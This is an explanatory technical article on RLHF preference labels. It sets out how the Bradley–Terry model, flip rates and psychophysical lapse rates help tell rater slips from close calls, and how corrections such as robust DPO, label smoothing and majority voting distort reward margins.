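# Telling label errors from close calls in preference comparisons

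## What a preference label records and why two raters may differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of which answers are better. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then marks the response they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the mark together form a comparison, or preference pair, and the mark is its label. Developers collect thousands of comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This second model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

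*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep learning. Raters compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers used comparisons instead of scores because in some domains people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one. Developers of language models later applied the same method to text.

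Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response is the better of the two shown, and often not a correct answer in any absolute sense. Both responses may be right, or both wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred before training. A rater who saw the difference at once and one who hesitated for five minutes then leave identical records if they chose the same response.

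### The Bradley–Terry model and the margin

To turn labels into rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

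P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

The margin Δ is the amount by which one reward exceeds the other. When the margin is zero, each response is equally likely to be preferred. Each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 2.7, so the probability that it is preferred approaches 1 but never reaches it. Christiano and colleagues compare the margin to the difference in Elo points between two chess players, which predicts how often each player will win.

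Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Fang and colleagues note. A unit of margin does not represent a fixed amount of quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the reward gap from a noise scale that can vary from prompt to prompt, and shows that doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. The labels can therefore show only the gap relative to the noise. A near-equal pair, with a margin close to zero, may be two responses of the same quality or two that differ in a way raters find hard to judge.

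In training, the reward model assigns a reward to each response, and the penalty for a comparison is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the predicted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 when Δ is 2 and 2.13 when Δ is −2. In the second case, the predicted rewards contradict the label, and training raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's.

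The formula also predicts how often raters will disagree. Suppose two raters choose independently, each preferring the better response with probability p. They disagree when exactly one of them picks the better response. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1−p), so the probability that they disagree is 2p(1−p).

| Margin Δ | Probability of preferring the better response, p | Chance that two raters disagree, 2p(1−p) |
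|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Two raters disagree almost as often when one response is better by up to half a unit of margin as when the responses are equal. Even at a margin of 1, where the better response wins nearly three times in four, two raters disagree 39% of the time, and a panel of five would be unanimous only about one time in five. At a margin of 4, two raters should disagree on only about one pair in 28, so a split vote is surprising there but unremarkable when the margin is small.

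### Four reasons for a split label

The rest of this section uses an example from Lambert. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One blunt reply says the user will be fine and should practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one practice run and one or two main points to remember, and tells the user to rest. Suppose the warm reply's reward is 0.5 higher. A label for the blunt reply is then a contrary label, meaning one that favours the response with the lower reward, whatever the reason.

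A label for the blunt reply may come from a rater who found the choice close. The warm reply is kinder, but the blunt one is quicker to act on. The same rater may care more about kindness on Monday and more about speed on Thursday, and answer sincerely both times. Choice variability is the spread of labels that the Bradley–Terry model predicts at a given margin, and it is largest when the margin is zero. At a margin of 0.5 in favor of the warm reply, the model predicts 38 labels in 100 for the blunt one.

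People do change their answers in this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when the first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". Choice variability would produce a difference in this direction, whereas a constant rate of careless clicks would lower agreement equally in both groups. But with so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

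Another rater prefers the warm reply but clicks on the blunt one, or skims the prompt and takes it for a question about slide design. Either mistake is a slip, meaning that the label does not reflect the rater's judgement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as noise, which researchers can usually reduce by correcting the errors or improving the task. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a label is the reverse of the judgement behind it. It need not shrink as the margin grows, since a rater can click the wrong button even when one response is much worse.

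Raters may also disagree because they want different things. One rater may find reassurance from a chatbot cloying and always choose the blunt reply, while another always chooses the warm one, so asking them again wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll treat this kind of disagreement as signal because it reflects the beliefs and experience that people bring to a subjective task, and they advise researchers to preserve it.

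*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generation models, suggests how large this component can be. Agreement between different raters averaged 66.9%, while one rater who judged all 750 pairs of videos twice gave the same answer on 89.7% of them. If raters were interchangeable and disagreed only because of wavering and slips, this rater's two passes should have disagreed about as often as two different raters do. They disagreed about a third as often. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single rater, who may have been unusually consistent or may have remembered some answers, and because tastes in video may not vary as tastes in text do.

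Finally, a rater may think that neither reply is better, but many interfaces have no option for a tie. In such a forced choice, the rater must pick a reply, perhaps the one on the left, and the label records a preference the rater didn't have. An eight-point scale has the same effect, since a scale with an even number of points has no midpoint.

A tie also differs from a judgement that the two responses cannot be compared. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom or what a runaway trolley spares. Most people have no reason to choose an old sandwich over a plastic bag, or the reverse. But if the choice is between their mother and a thousand strangers, they have strong reasons on both sides and may be unable to decide. A rater could be similarly unable to choose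 between the two replies, convinced that the user needs comfort and equally convinced that comfort will make the panic worse. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a separate option for each case. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and left out the comparisons that raters felt unable to make.

### Two meanings of "wrong label"

A "wrong label" can mean a contrary label, which contradicts the reward ordering, or a slip, which the rater did not intend. A label is often one but not the other.

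If 100 raters compare the warm and blunt replies at a margin of 0.5, and all of them read carefully and click correctly, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 62 labels for the warm reply and 38 for the blunt one. Those 38 labels contradict the reward ordering, but they correctly record what the raters judged. Changing them to match the reward ordering would record judgements that the raters did not make. A label can also agree with the reward ordering and still be an error, as when a rater judges the blunt reply better but clicks the warm one by mistake. At this margin, 38% of misclicks land on the higher-reward response, compared with 2% at a margin of 4.

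In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated preference labels, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They drew 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher reward always won. In the noisy version, they sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the response with the lower reward could win without anyone misreading or misclicking. How often that happens depends on the margin between the two rewards. If every pair had a margin of 1, about 27% of labels would favour the lower-reward response, and at a margin of 4 about 2% would, while the rate of rater mistakes would stay at zero.

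Researchers sometimes conflate these meanings. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated raters to test methods that learn from preferences. These raters can answer "equally preferable" when two rewards are close. Otherwise, the program draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry formula and then, with a set probability, reverses it to imitate an accidental error. The code therefore handles ties, choice variability and accidental errors separately. It does not model standing disagreement, because every simulated rater works from the same true reward. Yet when *B-Pref* reports that learning suffers, it groups the raters that sample their choices with those that make accidental errors, as teachers who can give "wrong labels".

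Standing disagreement complicates the first meaning because it is unclear whose reward defines the ordering. For the rater who dislikes reassurance, the blunt reply has the higher reward, so the label contradicts only the ordering that the raters are supposed to share.

### Where the randomness comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability but does not specify what is random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the early papers on RLHF left this unexplained, and they offer one possible account. In their account, each response has a fixed true reward, and each rater adds a personal bias to it. The rater always chooses the response with the higher biased value, so the only randomness is in which rater the developer draws from the population. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic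 distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, the share of raters who prefer A is exactly σ(Δ).

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) instead places the randomness in each rater's answers. Each rater has their own reward function, and the formula describes how that one person answers, with the least consistency when their own rewards for the two responses are close.

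*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the formula, from axioms about rational choice to sudden-death shoot-outs. One group goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, who in 1927 described a judge as perceiving the strength of each item with some error and then choosing the item that seems stronger. This leads to Bradley–Terry if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, and to a slightly different formula if they are normally distributed. Because so many different assumptions lead to the same formula, a good fit to a set of labels is weak evidence about how the raters made their choices.

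For the two replies to the nervous presenter, p = 0.62 has at least two readings. Under the first, 62% of raters always prefer the warm reply and 38% always prefer the blunt one, so all the spread the formula predicts comes from lasting disagreement between raters. Under the second, every rater leans toward the warm reply and picks it 62% of the time. One label from each of a thousand strangers would look the same either way, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate such cases. If raters see the pair a second time, their answers never change under the first reading but change 47% of the time under the second, assuming each rater's two answers are independent.

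## Variation that shrinks with the margin and errors that do not

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a judgement. A slip comes between the judgement and the label, so a formula for labels needs a second step. Suppose one response is better by a margin Δ. The rater judges in its favour with probability σ(Δ), and the label then reverses that judgement with probability ε, the flip rate. A label for the better response can come about in two ways. Either the rater judged in its favour and the label is faithful, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the rater judged against it and slipped, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives q, the probability that the label favours the better response:

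q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

The formula assumes that slips are equally likely at every margin. As the margin grows, σ(Δ) rises towards 1 and choice variability shrinks towards zero, but the slips remain, so q levels off at 1 − ε, or 0.95 with a flip rate of 0.05. If the warm reply to the nervous presenter were compared with a recipe for onion soup, nobody who read both would choose the recipe, but about one label in twenty would still go to it. The slope of the curve at smaller margins reflects choice variability, and the height at which it flattens reflects slips.

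### The 10% assumption

When fitting their reward model in 2017, Christiano and colleagues built in such a ceiling by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. A random answer matches the rater's own judgement half the time, so the probability of a label for the better clip becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9σ(Δ), or 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), which is the formula above with ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. They list the adjustment among several that early experiments had shown to be helpful, but they assumed the 10% figure.

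The ceiling reduces the effect of a label that contradicts a confident prediction. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a label that contradicts a predicted margin of 10 incurs a penalty of about 10, and each further unit of margin adds about one more. With ε = 0.05, the penalty never exceeds 3.0. The label also has less influence on the predicted rewards. When it contradicts a predicted margin of 4, reducing that margin lowers the plain penalty by about 0.98 per unit, but the penalty with a ceiling by only 0.24. Training therefore largely disregards labels that look like slips. This helps only if ε is about right, because too high a value also discounts sincere judgements.

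*B-Pref*, the benchmark with simulated raters, has a separate setting for each kind of variation. In the "Stoc" setting, the program draws every choice from the Bradley–Terry formula and never reverses one. In the "Mistake" setting, the simulated rater always identifies the better clip, but the program then reverses 10% of the answers, whatever the margin. "Stoc" produces more contrary labels than "Mistake" when the margin is below about 2.2 and fewer when it is above. Lee and colleagues tested the settings one at a time to isolate their effects. When both are used together, the labels follow the formula for q.

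### Why close pairs reveal nothing about slips

The derivative of q with respect to ε shows how much the labels change when the flip rate does:

dq/dε = 1 − 2σ(Δ)

At a margin of zero, σ(Δ) is one half and the derivative is zero. The raters' judgements split evenly on average, and reversing some of them at random doesn't change that, so no number of labels on equal pairs can reveal the flip rate. On nearly equal pairs, random reversals change the expected split only slightly.

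The table shows the effect at other margins. Its last column gives the number of labels a developer would need to tell a flip rate of 0.05 from zero if the margin were already known. The calculation assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power. Such a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the flip rate is zero, and misses a flip rate of 0.05 one time in ten.

| Margin Δ | Contrary labels, ε = 0 | Contrary labels, ε = 0.05 | Labels needed |
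|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.0% | about 16,500 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | about 3,900 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | about 840 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | about 140 |

The figures come from the usual normal approximation,

n = [1.96√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 1.28√(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₀ − q₁)²,

where q₀ is the probability of a label for the better response without slips and q₁ is the probability with them. At a margin of 4, a developer with 140 labels would expect two or three contrary ones if nobody slipped and about nine if the flip rate were 0.05. (With counts this small the approximation is slightly optimistic.) At a margin of 0.5, the developer would have to distinguish about 6,230 contrary labels from about 6,430 in a sample of 16,500. A dataset can therefore be very large and still say almost nothing about slips, if most of its pairs are close.

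Developers do not know the margin in advance, which makes it harder to tell label errors from close calls. If 39.0% of the labels on a single pair are contrary, the cause may be a margin of 0.5 with a flip rate of 0.05, or a margin of 0.45 with a flip rate of zero. Collecting more labels on the same pair will not show which explanation is correct.

### Margins that come out too small

A developer who ignores slips will attribute every contrary label to choice variability and so underestimate the margins. Suppose the true margin is 4 and the flip rate is 0.05. About 93.4% of labels favour the better response, for which the plain Bradley–Terry model gives a margin of ln(0.934/0.066), or about 2.65. A true margin of 1 comes out as about 0.89. The large margin shrinks by about a third and the small one by about a ninth, so the better response in each pair still has the higher reward, but the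 distances between rewards are distorted. Given enough labels, the fitted margin cannot exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, however large the true margin is.

This distortion can also reveal slips without any margin being known beforehand. Suppose response A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2. Rewards are single numbers, so A must beat C by 4. A developer who ignored slips would fit each of the smaller margins as 1.68, add them to get 3.36, and predict that 3.4% of labels would favour C over A, when 6.6% actually would. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages without a ceiling, but something other than slips could also cause the mismatch, such as a choice curve that is not quite logistic.

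Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, had met the same problem before RLHF existed. In a typical experiment, an observer looks for a faint signal and reports which of two alternatives contained it. The psychometric function gives the probability of a correct answer at stimulus strength x. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

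where F rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. With two alternatives, γ is 0.5, the success rate of pure guessing. The lapse rate λ is the probability of a wrong answer when the stimulus is so strong that nobody who was paying attention could miss it, so the curve has a ceiling of 1 − λ. Stimulus strength corresponds to the margin here, and the lapse rate to ε.

Many experimenters had set λ to zero. Wichmann and Hill showed the danger of this with a constructed example of six blocks of 50 trials. On the last trial of the final block, where the signal is strongest, the observer blinks, has to guess and guesses wrong. When λ is fixed at zero, this one answer out of 300 cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve predicts almost perfect performance at that strength, which makes even one error extremely improbable, so the fit can accommodate the error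 only by flattening the whole curve. If λ can vary, its estimate rises to 0.014 and the slope barely changes, to 1.062. In preference comparisons, a flatter psychometric function corresponds to smaller fitted margins.

Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 experiments, with lapse rates from 0 to 0.05, between 120 and 960 trials, and seven ways of spreading the trials over weak and strong stimuli. Setting λ to zero made slope estimates up to 30% too low, mainly where the design included stimuli that observers nearly always got right. More trials did not reduce the bias. The estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value, and with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. They recommended estimating λ along with the other parameters, constrained to between 0 and 0.06, and reported that this made the estimates of threshold and slope "essentially unbiased"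 with 480 trials or more.

They also tried fixing λ at small values above zero, which is closer to what Christiano and colleagues did. This worked only when the true lapse rate was within about 0.01 of the assumed one. In Wichmann's experiments, even a single observer's estimated lapse rate ranged from 0 to 0.05 across data sets, so no single fixed value would have fit all of that observer's data. A fixed flip rate of 0.05 for every rater carries the same risk.

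Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that assuming no lapses biases the results. But when he let the lapse rate vary, the fix Wichmann and Hill had suggested, significant and systematic bias remained in both threshold and slope. *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, a page on his laboratory's website, adds that the bias was especially marked when an adaptive method used earlier answers to choose the next stimulus. Such methods tend to avoid strong stimuli because the answers are already predictable, but those are the trials that would reveal lapses. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data with few or no trials near the ceiling contain virtually no information about the lapse rate.

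Wichmann and Hill themselves found that their estimates of λ were poor, even when their estimates of the threshold and slope were good. Lapses are rare, and those on difficult trials can't be distinguished from ordinary errors. They accepted this because they wanted λ only as a correction, but it is a failure for someone who wants to know how often raters slip. Prins's remedies include estimating one lapse rate from all of an observer's data and using an adaptive method that presents easy stimuli whenever they would make the estimates of threshold or slope more precise.

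Preference datasets can have the same gap. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. The models seldom disagree about pairs with an obvious winner, so this method probably yields few labels near the ceiling. It saves the raters' time but leaves ε almost unmeasured.

Not every error on an easy trial is a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of judgements about the rate of flashes and beeps, counts errors as lapses only if they persist as the curve levels off. Errors on an experiment's easiest trials may mean that those trials were not easy enough. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that the influence of earlier trials on the current choice can also produce such errors. With preference labels, lasting disagreement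 between raters can also keep the curve from reaching 100%. If one rater in twenty prefers the response that the others reject, the favourite's share of labels levels off at 95% even when no rater makes a mistake.

### Choices with one right answer

People often change their answer when they face the same pair of lotteries twice, and economists have proposed three kinds of model to explain this. In a Fechner model, each lottery has a fixed value for the person, but the person perceives it with new random error each time. The Bradley–Terry model is a Fechner model when its randomness comes from errors of perception. In a random-preference model, tastes shift from one occasion to the next and each choice follows the tastes of the moment exactly, like a rater who cares about kindness on Monday and speed on Thursday. In a constant-error model, tastes are fixed, but the person has the same small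 chance of picking the wrong lottery in every choice. Economists call such an error a tremble.

*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) included some pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, to tell the models apart. The dominant lottery usually had a 0.05 higher chance of the best prize and a 0.05 lower chance of the worst. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the dominated lottery, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet a Fechner model predicts frequent mistakes because the lotteries are close in value, while a random-preference model predicts none because the dominant lottery is better whatever the person's tastes at the time.

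Each of the 92 participants made 45 choices twice. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, a later paper by Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), reports the results. In the 40 pairs where neither lottery dominated the other, people changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases (18.4%). In the five pairs where one did, they chose the dominated lottery in 13 of 920 choices (1.4%).

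Trembles alone cannot explain both the 18.4% of answers that changed and the 13 dominated choices. A person with fixed tastes changes an answer only when exactly one of the two choices is a mistake, so an error rate e produces changes with probability 2e(1 − e). To reach 18.4%, e would have to be about 10%, and people would then have chosen the dominated lottery about 94 times. Accordingly, the constant-error model did badly in Loomes and Sugden's comparison. The Fechner model predicted more dominated choices than people made, and the random-preference model could not explain the few they did make. Most of the changed answers therefore look like choice variability, and a small number look like slips.

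*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) fitted combinations of these models to the answers of two groups of 46 people who each made 90 choices. The totals match those of the 1998 experiment, so this is probably a reanalysis of the same answers, not a separate confirmation. The best fit combined random preferences with a tremble. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, which suggests that a flip rate measured in a rater's first hour may be too high for later hours.

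The results from the dominated lotteries leave some room for doubt. As Loomes and colleagues point out, people may notice dominance and discard the worse lottery before weighing the two. A Fechner model with that extra step would also predict few dominated choices. Slips may also be more common than 1.4% on ordinary pairs, if an obvious answer takes less attention to get right.

The idea also applies to preference labels. A developer could pair the warm reply with a copy whose last sentence breaks off halfway. The copy is only a little worse, but raters have no reason to want the fault, whether they value kindness or speed. Nearly all labels favoring the copy would be slips, including those from raters who did not read to the end. Because raters choose reliably between the two, the pair has a large margin despite the small difference in quality. Such pairs would supply the labels near the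 ceiling that are missing from a dataset of close calls.

### A test on human preferences

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a constant chance of error improves the fit to real answers (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the trip, and coins, roadblocks and road surfaces change the score by less. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". After exclusions, the dataset held 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

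The study mainly compared two ideas of what people judge when they compare routes. Research in this area usually assumes that they add up the rewards along each route. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge regret, meaning how far a route falls short of the best possible driving. They illustrate the difference with one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total so far because only the second has been penalized for a collision, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

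They measured fit by the average penalty on answers held back from the fitting. Guessing at random scores 0.69, total reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, where lower is better. A developer who used total reward to estimate slips would see a large margin in favour of the car heading for the wall, and would mistake sensible answers for errors that persist at large margins. Even if every click was right, a ceiling fitted to those answers would be too low because the margins were wrong.

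When Knox and colleagues added a constant probability of error to the regret model, the penalty stayed at 0.573. This suggests that slips were too rare to matter in this sample, but Knox and colleagues had already excluded the people most likely to slip. They dropped participants who did poorly on questions about the game, and anyone who had preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. The second check works like a dominated lottery, since no reasonable person would prefer hitting the sheep. Only 50 of 143 participants remained, so the result is weak evidence about the flip rate in unscreened labels.

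The dataset was also small for detecting flips. A model that predicts every answer with 74% confidence, and is right 74% of the time, scores an average penalty of 0.573. In the Bradley–Terry model, 74% corresponds to a margin of just over 1. At a margin of 1, detecting a flip rate of 0.05 takes about 3,900 labels even when the margin is known, more than twice as many as Knox and colleagues had. The comparison is rough because their pairs covered a range of margins, and the wider ones would have been more informative. Still, an unchanged penalty is compatible with no slips among those 50 people, and probably also with a flip rate of a few per cent.

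## What happens when close calls are counted as flipped labels

The flip rate is hard to measure because flipped labels show up clearly only on pairs with an obvious winner. A developer can more easily measure disagreement, by comparing two raters' labels or checking them against an expert's. But a developer who treats all of that disagreement as flips and then fits a Bradley–Terry model counts the disagreement on close pairs twice, because the model already predicts it.

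Published noise rates can lead readers to count close calls as flipped labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of "noisy" pairs in preference data at 20–40%. The results it collects include 19–37% for crowd workers and 21–37% for reward models. It calls a preference noisy when it disagrees with a reference, such as a domain expert's preference, so the figure mixes slips with close calls, lasting disagreements and any mistakes in the reference. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the range and gives "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as examples of noise, but models all of it as labels that reverse at random with one fixed probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) groups disagreement, mistakes and flipped labels together, and suggests a flip rate between 0.05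 and 0.2 for most real data.

Rates this high can arise without any slips. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. One of Gao and colleagues' simulated raters follows the same formula after dividing each margin by a temperature, which they raised until the labels reached a chosen noise rate. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the margin unchanged, the rate is between 20% and 25% for summaries of Reddit posts and just under 30% for chatbot dialogues. If their reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters who never slipped would still produce labels that count as 20–30% noisy.

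### The double count step by step

Suppose that raters never slip, so the share of labels for the better response is q = σ(Δ). An analyst collects two labels on each pair and finds that they disagree on 37.5% of pairs. The analyst assumes that every pair has one right answer and that only flips cause disagreement. Under that assumption, two labels disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate. This equals 0.375 when ε is 0.25, so the analyst estimates a flip rate of 0.25 when the true rate is zero.

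Next, the analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model with a correction for flips. Inverting the flip formula gives the fitted margin Δ′:

σ(Δ′) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the warm and blunt replies, the true margin is 0.5, so q is 0.622. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.745, which corresponds to a margin of 1.07. The same calculation turns a true margin of 1 into a margin of 3.23. For a true margin of 2, it gives 1.26, which is more than any probability can be. No finite margin fits, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart until something else stops it.

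The breakdown begins at a margin of about 1.10, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts 25% contrary labels. The assumed flips account for all of them, leaving none for choice variability, so in the fitted model raters always judge the better response to be better. The same thing happens at any positive margin if the analyst sets ε to the pair's own share of contrary labels, 1 − q, because the numerator and denominator are then both 2q − 1 and the corrected probability is 1. A rate averaged over the whole dataset has this effect on the clearer pairs and inflates the margins of the closer ones. With the 33.6% rate from the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, no pair with a margin above 0.68 would have a finite solution.

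Smaller rates distort margins less. With ε = 0.10, a true margin of 1 becomes 1.32 and a margin of 2 becomes 3.71, and the breakdown begins at a true margin of about 2.20. With ε = 0.2, the top of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a margin of 1 roughly doubles and the breakdown begins at 1.39.

These figures apply when each pair has many labels and the reward model is flexible enough to match them. Most real pairs have only one label, and the model has to generalise from similar pairs, so the fitted margins would be less extreme and less tidy. The correction would still shift them in the same direction.

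### Inverse correction and label smoothing

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the model now gives the response and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The penalty is again −log σ(Δ). A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

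Two variants of DPO include a flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the expected contribution of flipped labels. If L is the penalty for the recorded label and L_rev the penalty for its reverse, their robust penalty is

[(1 − ε)L − εL_rev] / (1 − 2ε).

When labels really do flip at rate ε, this equals, on average, the penalty on the unflipped labels. Minimising it gives the inverse formula above, so it also inflates the margins when there are no slips.

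Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the reversed penalty instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε)L + εL_rev.

Counting close calls as flipped labels is label smoothing. With ε = 0.10, training treats each label as having a 10% chance of being wrong. The fitted probability moves from q to (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), which adds imaginary flips to the labels, whereas the robust variant removes flips. If no labels were flipped by mistake, smoothing makes the margins too small.

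| True margin | Inverse correction, ε = 0.10 | Inverse correction, ε = 0.25 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.10 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 3.23 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 3.71 | no finite value | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | no finite value | no finite value | 2.05 | 1.05 |

The variants also differ in how hard they push two rewards apart during training. In plain DPO, the push is proportional to σ(−Δ), where Δ is the margin the model currently predicts in favour of the label, so it fades as Δ grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust variant adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight and the conservative one subtracts ε. With ε = 0.10, the robust weight never falls below 0.125, even on pairs that the model already predicts with near certainty. The conservative weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.20 and is negative at larger margins, which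 pulls the rewards back together.

Label smoothing shrinks margins further when labels have really flipped, rather than undoing the flips. If 10% of labels flip, a true margin of 1 looks like 0.78, and smoothing reduces it to 0.61. Smoothing may still be a useful guard against overconfidence, but it does not estimate what raters would have chosen without slips.

A third method includes the flips in the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10% assumption. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do the same but let ε vary from pair to pair. With enough labels, and where a finite solution exists, this method gives the same margin as the inverse correction for the same ε. Xu and colleagues separate the rater's judgement, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, from later flips caused by outside factors such as distraction. Yet they interpret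 a flip probability of 0.5 as "inherent ambiguity in the preference signal", which a margin of zero already represents without any flips.

Inflated margins change what the language model writes. Under the standard training objective, a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/β). Suppose β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, and the warm and blunt replies are equally likely before training. With the true margin of 0.5, the trained model would choose the blunt reply over the warm one 27% of the time. With the inflated margin of 1.07, that falls to about 10%, although 38% of labels favour the blunt reply. With an infinite margin, the model would never produce the worse response, whatever the value of β.

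### Majority votes

Some developers collect several labels on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Voting removes many slips, but also choice variability. If the warm reply wins each vote with probability 0.62, it wins a majority of five with probability 0.72. A Bradley–Terry model that treats the majority's choice as a single label will fit a margin of 0.95 instead of the true 0.5. A true margin of 1 becomes 1.95, and a margin of 2 becomes 4.25. As the panel grows, the better response becomes almost certain to win unless the two are exactly equal, so close calls start to look like obvious choices.

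The distortion from majority voting is easier to correct than the one from a false flip rate. Taking the majority of five votes roughly doubles every margin in this range, so a developer could compensate by doubling β. An assumed flip rate of 0.25 roughly doubles a margin of 0.5, more than triples a margin of 1 and makes a margin of 2 infinite, so no single value of β can correct all three. Voting is harder to correct for when panels differ in size, because larger panels increase margins more. Developers can avoid the problem by training on every label separately, which preserves the difference between a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote.

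### The case for treating every contrary label as noise

The size of the margin may not matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If a developer generates sixteen responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards leaves the choice unchanged. For this purpose, a label that favours the worse response is misleading whether it came from a close call or a wrong click. Sun and colleagues also point out that predicting probabilities accurately as well is potentially harder than just getting the order right.

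Their language follows from this aim. They assume only that raters are more likely to order a pair correctly as the gap in reward grows. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this assumption. In one worked example, they call about 67.5% of labels "correctly labelled". The other 32.5% come entirely from the Bradley–Terry formula. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish "mislabeled" noise, which has a constant rate, from "uncertain" noise, which depends on the margin, but give both a "flip probability".

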